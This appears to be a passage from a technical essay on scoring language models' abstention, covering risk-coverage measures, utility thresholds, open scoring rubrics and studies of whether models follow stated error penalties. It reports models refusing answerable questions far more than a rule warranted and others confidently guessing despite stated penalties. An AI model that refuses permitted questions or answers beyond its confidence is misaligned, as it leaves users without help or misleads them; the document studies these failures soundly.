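With coverage on the horizontal axis, risk on the vertical axis and a threshold of 0.75, the line of zero utility is horizontal at a risk of 25%. Points on this line are worth exactly as much as declining every question, and points below it are worth more. The line for a utility of 0.1 starts at 10% coverage and no risk, rises steeply to 20% risk at 50% coverage, and then rises more slowly to 22.5% at full coverage. C is on this line when it gives its five more confident answers, so a model that answered everything would need an error rate of 22.5% to match it. Lines of higher utility start further to the right and stay lower. A higher threshold lowers all of these lines.

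The best cutoff is where the model's curve touches the line with the highest utility. Giving as many answers as possible while keeping risk below 1 − t can lead to a worse cutoff. At a threshold of 0.75, B could give nine answers, two of them wrong, and its 22% risk would still be under the 25% limit. Its utility would be 0.1, compared with 0.7 if it stopped after seven. At this threshold, each additional answer should have a better than 75% chance of being right, but a limit on selective risk applies only to the average, so B's correct answers can offset avoidable errors.

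A model can have better confidence scores and still do worse than if it never answered. Terven and colleagues trained a separate checker to decide which of a model's trivia answers to release, then tried it on NQ-Open, a set of questions typed into a search engine. Compared with the model's own recalibrated P(True) score, the checker raised the AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787 and lowered the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.172. But at a threshold of 0.65, answering is better than abstaining only if selective risk is below 35%, and 45.7% of the answers the checker released were wrong.

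### Confident errors and the generalized curve

AURC gives far more weight to errors made with high confidence. An error on the most confident answer raises every point on the curve and sets the risk at the first point to 100%. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive the weights for a large test in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. An error's weight is −ln(1 − u), where u is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the edge of the most confident 1%, and 6.9 at the edge of the most confident 0.1%.

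*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that a better model can therefore have a worse AURC. For example, two more invented models, D and E, each answer ten questions, with a different confidence for each answer. D gets eight right, and its errors are its most and least confident answers. E gets seven right, and its errors rank fourth, fifth and sixth in confidence. D is more accurate and has a higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), yet its AURC is 0.303 and E's is 0.259. Nearly all of D's AURC comes from the error in its most confident answer.

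Their remedy is to divide the errors by the number of all questions instead of the number answered:

generalized risk = number answered wrongly / number of questions = coverage × selective risk

The area under this curve is the AUGRC. The weight of an error now falls in equal steps from the top of the list to the bottom. D scores 0.11 and E 0.18, so D comes out ahead. A scores 0.165, B 0.060 and C 0.140. On a large test the AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

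AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This is half the probability that, if you draw two answers at random, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. (For A, B and C the formula gives values 0.015 lower than the ones above, because it joins the points with straight lines. The gap is the error rate divided by 2n, so it shrinks as the test grows.)

Traub and colleagues compared thirteen confidence scores on six sets of images, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the sets. On one set of small photographs, a method scored better on AURC than its rival despite lower accuracy and worse ranking. The reversal came from a handful of confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures.

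Tests of language models have the same problem with labels. When Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses, 40 of the 62 that automatic matching had marked as errors were correct. They didn't pick the sample to be representative, so the overall rate of such mistakes may be quite different. Still, an apparent error at the top of a ranking, where AURC gives errors the most weight, may be a correct answer in wording that automatic matching missed.

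AUGRC also has a simple connection to costs. Multiplying out the utility formula gives

utility at t = coverage − generalized risk / (1 − t)

Lines of equal utility on a plot of generalized risk are therefore straight and parallel, with a slope of 1 − t. Utility averaged over all coverages on a large test is ½ − AUGRC/(1 − t). The model with the lower AUGRC therefore has the higher average utility at any threshold, provided that coverage is chosen at random.

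No clinic does that, and AURC's emphasis on confident errors may be closer to what matters in high-stakes advice. At a threshold of 0.95, E can score 0.3 by giving only its three most confident answers. D's most confident answer is wrong, so it can do no better than abstain throughout and score 0. D's advantage in AUGRC comes entirely from coverages that nobody with such a threshold would use. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area when some coverages are irrelevant, which seems right, but the evaluator then has to know the stakes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes a similar point about areas in general. A policy that does best at coverages of 50% to 70% can have the best area and still be the wrong choice for someone who needs 80%.

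For models of equal accuracy, the formula above makes AUGRC a linear function of AUROC, so for A, B and C it adds nothing to the AUROC values already given. AUGRC also requires marking many answers, which is expensive if a doctor has to mark each one. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied how many answers an evaluator must mark to be certain which of several classifiers is best. For accuracy, it is enough to mark the cases where the classifiers disagree. In 108 comparisons, that was never enough for AUGRC, because two classifiers can give the same wrong answer with different confidence. Even an evaluator who knew in advance which cases to mark would have needed to mark 56–57% of all cases on average.

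### Where the measures disagree

The table shows the three example models under every measure so far. The last two rows use a threshold of 0.75. In the first, each model answers when its stated confidence reaches the threshold. In the second, the evaluator instead chooses the confidence cutoff that maximizes utility.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.292 | 0 | A and C |
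| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | B |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.271 | 0.200 | C |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.065 | 0.235 | B |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.060 | 0.140 | B |
| Utility, own confidence | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | C |
| Utility, best cutoff | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | B |

ECE doesn't depend on ranking, which is why A gets a perfect score. AURC, AUGRC and AUROC depend only on ranking and accuracy, so the choice of cutoff doesn't affect them. B has the best possible curve, but its inflated confidence makes it answer everything, which puts it at the far right end. Raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.97 moves B to the best point on the same curve.

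The same model wins here on the Brier score and on utility with each model's own confidence, but only because of the threshold used. At a threshold of 0.975, B wins easily on utility, as an earlier table showed.

The relevant row depends on whether the user can change the cutoff. For a parent who takes the stated confidence at face value, B is the worst of the three. A clinic with a few hundred graded questions could set its own cutoff, and B would then be by far the best. A fair test would set the cutoff on one batch of questions and measure utility on another, because the 0.97 cutoff is easy to find only when the wrong answers are already known.

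None of these measures distinguishes a wrong dose of "11 ml" from a wrong dose of "100 ml". *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models have the same AURC and excess AURC if their errors fall at the same positions when answers are ranked by confidence, even if one model's errors do far more harm. ECE and the Brier score also ignore harm, because they use only the model's confidence and whether the answer was right.

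Weighting each error by its harm does not quite fix this, because it ignores the value of a correct answer. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right, where an error costs 0.1, with one that has a 90% chance, where an error costs 1. The expected harm is 0.09 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so a harm-weighted curve would rank the nearly worthless first answer above the second. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected utilities are 0.01 and 0.80.

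Their own measure gives each question a separate error penalty and averages utility over all coverages. To set the penalties, they had language models pick, from four questions at a time, the ones where failure would do the most and the least damage. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one produced by 25 people. That is good enough to tell a dosing question from a trivia question, but a hospital would probably want to set its own penalties.

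### When the model chooses its own coverage

An evaluator needs an answer and a score for every question to draw a risk–coverage curve. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to some questions supplies neither for them, so the evaluator can plot only a single point, given by the chatbot's coverage and selective risk.

Comparing the risks of two such points can be misleading when their coverage differs. At a threshold of 0.75, C gives five answers with a risk of 20%, while B gives all ten with a risk of 30%. But if B gave only its five most confident answers, its risk would be zero. To compare how well two models choose what to answer, the evaluator should keep only the most confident answers from the model that answers more, so that both have the same coverage.

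Even without scores to determine which answers to withhold, the evaluator can withhold answers at random, which lowers coverage and leaves the expected risk unchanged. A model with higher coverage and lower risk than another can therefore always match the other's coverage and make fewer errors. When one model has both higher coverage and higher risk, which point is better depends on the threshold.

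Lei and colleagues provide many such points. They gave twenty models 15,000 questions and allowed them to refuse. The models should decline half of the questions, for instance because necessary information is missing. Their answer rates ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published rates imply that, per 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 37.5 correct answers and 30.0 wrong ones, a selective risk of 44%. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 30.9 correct answers and 11.9 wrong ones, a risk of 28%. Only 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly 25 additional answers were right, so they are worth having only at a threshold below 0.27. For medical advice, Gemini's point is clearly better. This doesn't establish that Gemini's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because if GPT-5.6 Sol withheld its least confident answers until it answered as rarely as Gemini, its risk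 might be above or below 28%.

A change to a single model can also shift its coverage. When MiMo V2.5 reasoned at length before answering, it got 74% of the answerable questions right, up from 60%. But its coverage also rose from 50% to 69%, and it declined only 58% of the questions it should have, down from 82%. An evaluator who looked only at the answerable half of the questions would have seen only the improvement.

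A model that only answers or refuses gives a single point on the risk–coverage plot. Asking it for a confidence score with each response gives a curve, because the threshold for accepting an answer can then be varied. Lei and colleagues asked five models for such scores, and for all five the scores ranked the responses better than the choice between answering and refusing did.

### Entropy scores at strict error targets

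A risk–coverage curve can have a low area under it and still never reach the risk that a strict threshold requires. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined the low-risk part of the curve for four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used short-answer questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams).

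Three of their scores were based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. The best known, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and is zero when they all mean the same thing. The researchers compared these scores with a probe, an internal classifier of the same kind as P(IK).

Semantic entropy had a good AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA. But a large share of Qwen's answers had an entropy of almost exactly zero, and some of these were errors that the model repeated in every sample. The answers with near-zero entropy are tied at the top of the ranking, much as all of model A's answers are tied, so no cutoff can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. If 15% of the tied answers are wrong, selective risk can't fall below 15%, however few questions the model answers.

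Phillips and colleagues call this a risk floor. Their clearest example is Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where filtering by entropy scores could not reduce risk to 15% at any useful coverage. By the utility formula, a filter that can't reduce risk below 15% is no better than always abstaining when the threshold is 0.85 or higher.

They also tested whether cutoffs chosen on one set of questions met their error targets on another, using targets between 5% and 30%. With Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy filters missed strict targets by a wide margin. Combining entropy with the probe's score reduced the lowest achievable error rate and brought the actual error rate much closer to the target. In most of the other settings, the combination also reduced both the excess AURC and the average gap between actual and target error.

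The main exception was MedicalQA, the hardest set and the closest to real medical advice, where neither the probe nor the combination reliably reduced the gap for semantic entropy. The researchers think a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

The best single score also varied between models. On TriviaQA, the probe beat semantic entropy for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), but semantic entropy beat the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813). These are small models giving short answers, and a much larger one may have a lower floor or none. An evaluator can check this at the left end of the curve, which AUROC averages with everything else.

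### Abstention on SciFact and PubMedQA

Abdaljalil and colleagues based confidence on the evidence instead of the model's own answers. In their system, a language model breaks a scientific claim or question into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second, fixed model checks each condition against sentences from the literature. Confidence is high when the evidence strongly supports or strongly contradicts an essential condition. The researchers tested six language models to break down the claims and questions, using claims from SciFact and biomedical yes/no/maybe questions from PubMedQA.

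They conclude that abstention reduces errors substantially and matters more than the choice of model, because models differ little once coverage is the same. Their curves do show risk falling at lower coverages. At the coverages they report in figures, PubMedQA gives a different picture:

| Model | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 90% | Risk at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
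| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

For all six models, withholding the least confident tenth or fifth of the answers made the remaining answers slightly less accurate, because the withheld answers were right more often than the ones kept. The spread in risk across the models barely changed, from 21 points at full coverage to 20 points at 80%. A hospital that sent the least certain fifth of its questions to a doctor would not have improved the model's accuracy on the rest.

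On SciFact, risk fell from about 60% at full coverage to about 50% at 80% coverage, with almost no difference between models. Part of that similarity arises because the same checking model supplied the confidence scores for all six models.

A control experiment raises a bigger doubt about the SciFact result. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system labelled every claim "not enough information" and was 100% accurate, so that must have been the correct label for every claim tested. The SciFact figures therefore measure how often the system gives a verdict when it shouldn't, and they can't show whether it distinguishes true claims from false ones.

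## Telling the model how errors are scored

All the measures so far grade a model by a rule the model may never have been given. A student taking an exam usually knows whether wrong answers lose marks, and guesses or leaves a blank accordingly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose giving language models the same information. They call a question an open rubric if it states how the test scores errors and abstentions.

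### The case for open rubrics

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. They prove that, for a calibrated model and apart from small correction terms,

rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of statements misclassified

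A model can't tell whether a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, is true unless it has seen that fact. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about those birthdays, but most tests discourage this because they measure plain accuracy. At least one answer always has some chance of being right, and even a guess with a 1% chance scores 0.01 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading instructions could still give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair answer with made-up facts a 5 or 6.

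The next premise is that developers choose training data, methods and models by these scores, so tests that reward guessing lead to models that guess. Kalai and colleagues assert this without measuring it, and one of their own examples suggests that accuracy doesn't decide everything. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI still released the newer GPT-5-mini, which got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. But the example does show how badly accuracy can mislead, because any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

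Penalising errors is an old idea, which Kalai and colleagues credit to Chow. They propose also stating the penalty in the question. No single hidden penalty suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model that doesn't know the penalty can lose points for being bolder or more cautious than the evaluator intended.

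The rule can take two forms. A wrong answer can lose L points, or an abstention can earn partial credit of t, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the second form into the first:

correct: (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1

abstain: (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0

wrong: (0 − t)/(1 − t) = −L

A test-taker who maximises expected score would therefore behave the same way under both forms. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the second because they found it simpler to explain.

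When the penalty for wrong answers is zero, the open rubric includes an instruction never to abstain. Under that instruction, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy under the usual instructions came from abstaining when it could have guessed, not from having less knowledge than o4-mini.

### What happened on SimpleQA

To test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce errors, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

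In the table, the first number in each cell is the score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
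| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which the check reduced for GPT-5 from 44% of all questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a seven-point loss and might drop the check.

Under the stated rules, the check helped every model at every penalty. But the second column shows that it would already have helped under a hidden penalty of 1, so most of the incentive comes from penalising errors rather than from announcing the penalty. The improvement in the third column also comes from a different procedure. When its two answers disagreed, the model there picked the better one instead of abstaining, because abstaining is pointless when errors lose no points.

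Even without the check, announcing the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1. In all cases but one, models abstained more when the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so never answering would have scored higher.

### What following a threshold requires

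A model can abstain more under a stated rule without following it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a separate study from the child-counselling work of Moon, Jin and colleagues, sets out three requirements for following the rule. The model must be able to abstain, it must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

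Moon calls a policy compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold t. By this definition, example model B complies perfectly if its stated confidence matches its own probability. It still loses 2 points per question at t = 0.9 because its confidence is inflated, so a bad score doesn't prove that a model failed to follow the rule.

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, but a simple check can show that a model is not following the stated threshold. A model that follows the threshold and declines a question at 0.5 must also decline that question at 0.9, unless the change of threshold has changed its belief about the answer. The share of questions it answers should therefore never rise as the threshold rises.

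### Small open models

Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each saved at three stages of training, for a total of twelve checkpoints. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule to tell the model the probability below which it should abstain and the credit it would earn for abstaining.

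In half of the conditions, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Here are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Abstention should rise with the threshold, but when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who tested only one threshold with the line included might have concluded that the models had become suitably careful.

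A model that abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, so the flat second row is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would be correct to decline at all three thresholds. But four other open models had more room, abstaining on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line included, and their abstention still rose by at most 3.4 points.

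The individual decisions made without the line are harder to excuse, because on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, the model made a sequence of decisions that no fixed belief could produce, such as declining at a threshold of 0.5 but answering at 0.9. Moon notes that random variation, or an effect of the threshold on the model's beliefs, could explain some of these reversals.

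Without the line, all twelve checkpoints scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, with utilities from −1.08 to −0.23. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.33, so not every open model scores below zero.

### Supplying the probability

Moon separated the second requirement from the third by telling the models how likely their answers were to be correct. In this probe, the model receives a question, its earlier answer and a sentence stating that probability, such as 80%. It then receives the rule and must either give the answer or abstain. At 80%, it should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9.

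Moon scored the response to the threshold from 0, for a model that ignores it, to 1, for one that follows it exactly. The twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually also scores low, so Moon estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. That point should have matched the threshold as it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but for the final version of OLMo 3 it rose only from 0.55 to 0.68. For Tulu 3, it was below the lowest probability tested and seemed to fall as the threshold rose.

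The response may be weak partly because the models' own estimates differ from the supplied number. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's responses depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and described only "a quiz question" with a candidate answer, the average score rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's three checkpoints reached between 0.30 and 0.51. Including a real answer seems to interfere with applying the rule.

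Doing well in the probe didn't guarantee good decisions either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 in the probe and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with the "I abstain" line increased their abstention on real questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

The third requirement was the hardest to test. Moon compared the questions each checkpoint declined with those P(True) would have declined at the same coverage. On average, the checkpoints withheld more correct answers than P(True) would have, but some withheld fewer, and the difference depended on how Moon treated answers that changed from one prompt to the next.

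### From TriviaQA to PopQA

Software outside the model can apply a threshold if the model can't. Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers and released an answer only when the new score exceeded the threshold t, so raising t can never increase coverage. With labels from the same set of questions, this method beat the "I abstain" line by 0.13 in utility at a threshold of 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

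The advantage didn't hold consistently when the questions changed. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below zero, about 0.28 below the "I abstain" line. When the recalibration was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was conservative. It beat the line by 0.21 at a threshold of 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75.

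This is probably because TriviaQA's questions are easier, so a score that corresponded to 80% accuracy there corresponded to much lower accuracy on PopQA. If a clinic calibrated a model on common complaints and then used it on rare ones, the model would be overconfident, which is more dangerous than being too cautious.

### Larger and commercial models

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but the evidence is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimated GPT-4o's natural threshold at 77% and also gave it explicit thresholds from 0 to 100% on a four-option version of SimpleQA. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the threshold and the model's confidence affected its decisions about equally.

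GPT-4o was still far too cautious by the stated rule. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon points out that at a threshold of 10%, it abstained on 47% of the questions, although a random choice among four options would be right 25% of the time.

The prompt may explain some of this caution, because it mentioned an oracle that knows all the correct answers and then described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice. Under the earlier deferral rule, someone who can consult a perfect expert without penalty should always do so. GPT-4o may have been responding sensibly to the offer of help while ignoring part of the instruction.

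One point of confidence should offset one point of threshold. For the other three models in that study, it offset 1.05 points (DeepSeek), 1.49 (Qwen 80B) and 0.66 (Gemma 3 27B), compared with 1.80 for GPT-4o. Gemma had barely abstained under the original prompt, so the researchers tried twenty paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Its results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold when the wording is favourable, but not that it usually will.

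Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly responded to error penalties as high as 100, which imply a confidence threshold of 0.99 for answering. The paper describes them as frontier models, but most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty.

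GPT-5-nano was especially inconsistent. Its average stated confidence on that exam was 0.51, so it should have abstained on most questions at penalties of 10 or more. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues later applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence, all ten models' scores improved, but every model still averaged below zero at penalties of 10 or more.

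It isn't clear why the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the scoring rule and these models mostly didn't. Those four were larger, faced easier questions and were told they would get credit for abstaining, whereas these were told they would be penalized for errors. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both forms of the rule in a small test, but the choice may matter a lot for smaller models.

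### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the announced points for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. When the model abstained, they then asked for its best guess, so they could tell whether it had withheld a correct answer. Applying the threshold formula from earlier to their points gives the fourth column here:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Share of given answers that were wrong | Share of correct answers withheld |
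|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 10.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 5.8% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 9.4% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 32.3% |

The model should answer almost everything in the second row and almost nothing in the third, but its error rate differed by only two points between them. Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had practically no effect, so announcing a severe penalty would probably not help a clinic make this model careful.

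A large reward for abstaining made the model more cautious, but not cautious enough. In the last row, an abstention earns 40 times as much as a correct answer, so answering is never worthwhile. The model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

These results seem to conflict with Moon's. In Moon's prompts, t is also a reward for abstaining, yet raising it barely affected abstention. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward may matter more than its size. That would fit most of the evidence, but in the last row, an extreme reward seems to have some effect of its own.

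### Small changes of wording

The exact phrasing often mattered more than the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 0.75, Moon's twelve checkpoints abstained at these average rates:

| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The original rule | 20% |
| The rule as points lost for errors | 24% |
| A paraphrase that gives the points for each outcome | 35% |
| A paraphrase that says to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
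| The original rule, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The original rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Asking the model to be brief more than halved abstention, even though brevity has nothing to do with how harmful an error is. Simply telling the model it could say "I don't know" increased abstention far more than any version of the scoring rule that didn't specify a reply for abstaining.

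Such permission affects models very differently. In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain lowered coverage (the share of questions answered) from 99.9% to 70.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, and from 96.3% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. Copying a cautious instruction from one model's prompt to another's could therefore make the second model decline almost every question.

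Adding an answer option can also change the results. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small or fast commercial models on logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". Adding "Unknown" as a third option reduced accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had a similar effect. In one reply, the model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions, including medical ones.

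When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline, the models got about 66% of the questions they had declined right, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the models could answer these questions and that abstaining was a bias. At a threshold of 0.75, however, a model should decline a question it has a 66% chance of getting right.

These replies also may not have been abstentions. The two sets of logic questions normally include cases where the premises don't settle the matter and "Unknown" is the correct answer. A model that chooses "Unknown" may therefore be making a wrong claim about the logic rather than admitting ignorance. When asked why they chose it, the models nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable. An evaluator who counts every "Unknown" as an abstention would give these errors the same score as a careful "I don't know".

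Free-text replies cause a similar problem. Without the "I abstain" line, Moon's main grader counted 20.4% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those didn't declare an abstention in their first sentence. A simpler grader that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" found almost no abstentions for three of the four models.

### Scores from tests that penalise errors

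Some developers already report a penalised score. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, which is far too low for many kinds of advice. A model that answers everything and is right 60% of the time averages 0.2 points per question under this rule. At the paracetamol threshold of 0.95, where each wrong answer loses 19 points, the same model would average −7.

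The same arithmetic works for any test that reports both correct and wrong answers. In Lei and colleagues' results from the last section, Gemini 3.6 Flash has a net score of 0.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 0.08. At a penalty of 3, these scores fall to −0.05 and −0.53. Half of the questions in that test call for abstention, so these scores aren't comparable with those on SimpleQA.

Moon compares the scores of the four larger models with those of four small open ones at stated penalties of 3 and 9. The larger models answered the full SimpleQA, while the small ones answered 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test. The two groups also had different graders, so only large differences between their scores mean much.

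| Model | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −1.95 | −6.17 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −2.27 | −6.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −2.47 | −7.33 |

Gemini's score of −1.50 means that it answered at least 17% of the questions wrongly, even though it was told to abstain when less than 90% confident. It had the best score of all the models at a penalty of 3 but the worst of the four larger models at a penalty of 9, so it adjusted least to the higher penalty.

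At a penalty of 3, OLMo 3 answered only 24 of the 200 questions and got all 24 wrong. Its score was still nearly as good as GPT-5's because it answered so few questions, and at a penalty of 9 its score was slightly better. Under a high penalty, a more accurate but overconfident model can have the same average score as a less accurate one that rarely answers, so a test also needs to report coverage and selective risk to distinguish them.

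### Users rarely state a threshold

The parent asking about paracetamol will not tell the model to answer only if it is 95% sure. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule "have the advantage of ecological validity", meaning they resemble real use. They add that such tests could also measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, if the penalties were suited to each question.

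In their own data, GPT-5 got 49% of the SimpleQA questions right and 44% wrong when the prompt stated no scoring rule, which gives a utility of −0.83 at a penalty of 3. When the prompt stated that penalty, its utility was −0.31. An evaluator who tests only with open rubrics would report better behaviour than a user gets without mentioning the stakes.

One reply is that someone other than the user can state the threshold. A clinic can write 0.95 into the instructions that precede every conversation, so that an open-rubric test resembles the clinic's actual use quite closely. This works only if the model follows the instruction as the clinic worded it, which the clinic would have to check at several thresholds. It also requires one threshold to suit every message, which may not be possible if the same clinic hears from the man with the numb face.

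Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust its caution to a stated threshold. A general chatbot with no such instructions must also recognise from the parent's question that caution is needed. A test could measure this by giving the model only the parent's message and scoring the reply with a penalty that doctors had chosen in advance but the model hadn't been told. If the model guessed, running the same question with the penalty stated would show whether it had misjudged the stakes or couldn't act on them.

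## Deciding inside the model or by an outside threshold

A clinic that writes a 0.95 threshold into a model's instructions can't count on the model to apply it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave eleven models 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The stated penalty for a wrong answer ranged from none to 100 points. In about 70,000 replies, no model chose "I don't know".

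The clinic can also use a model whose training rewarded it for declining when unsure, so that the model itself decides whether to answer. Or it can let a fixed model answer everything and have separate software release only the answers whose confidence score passes a cutoff.

### What accuracy training does to abstention

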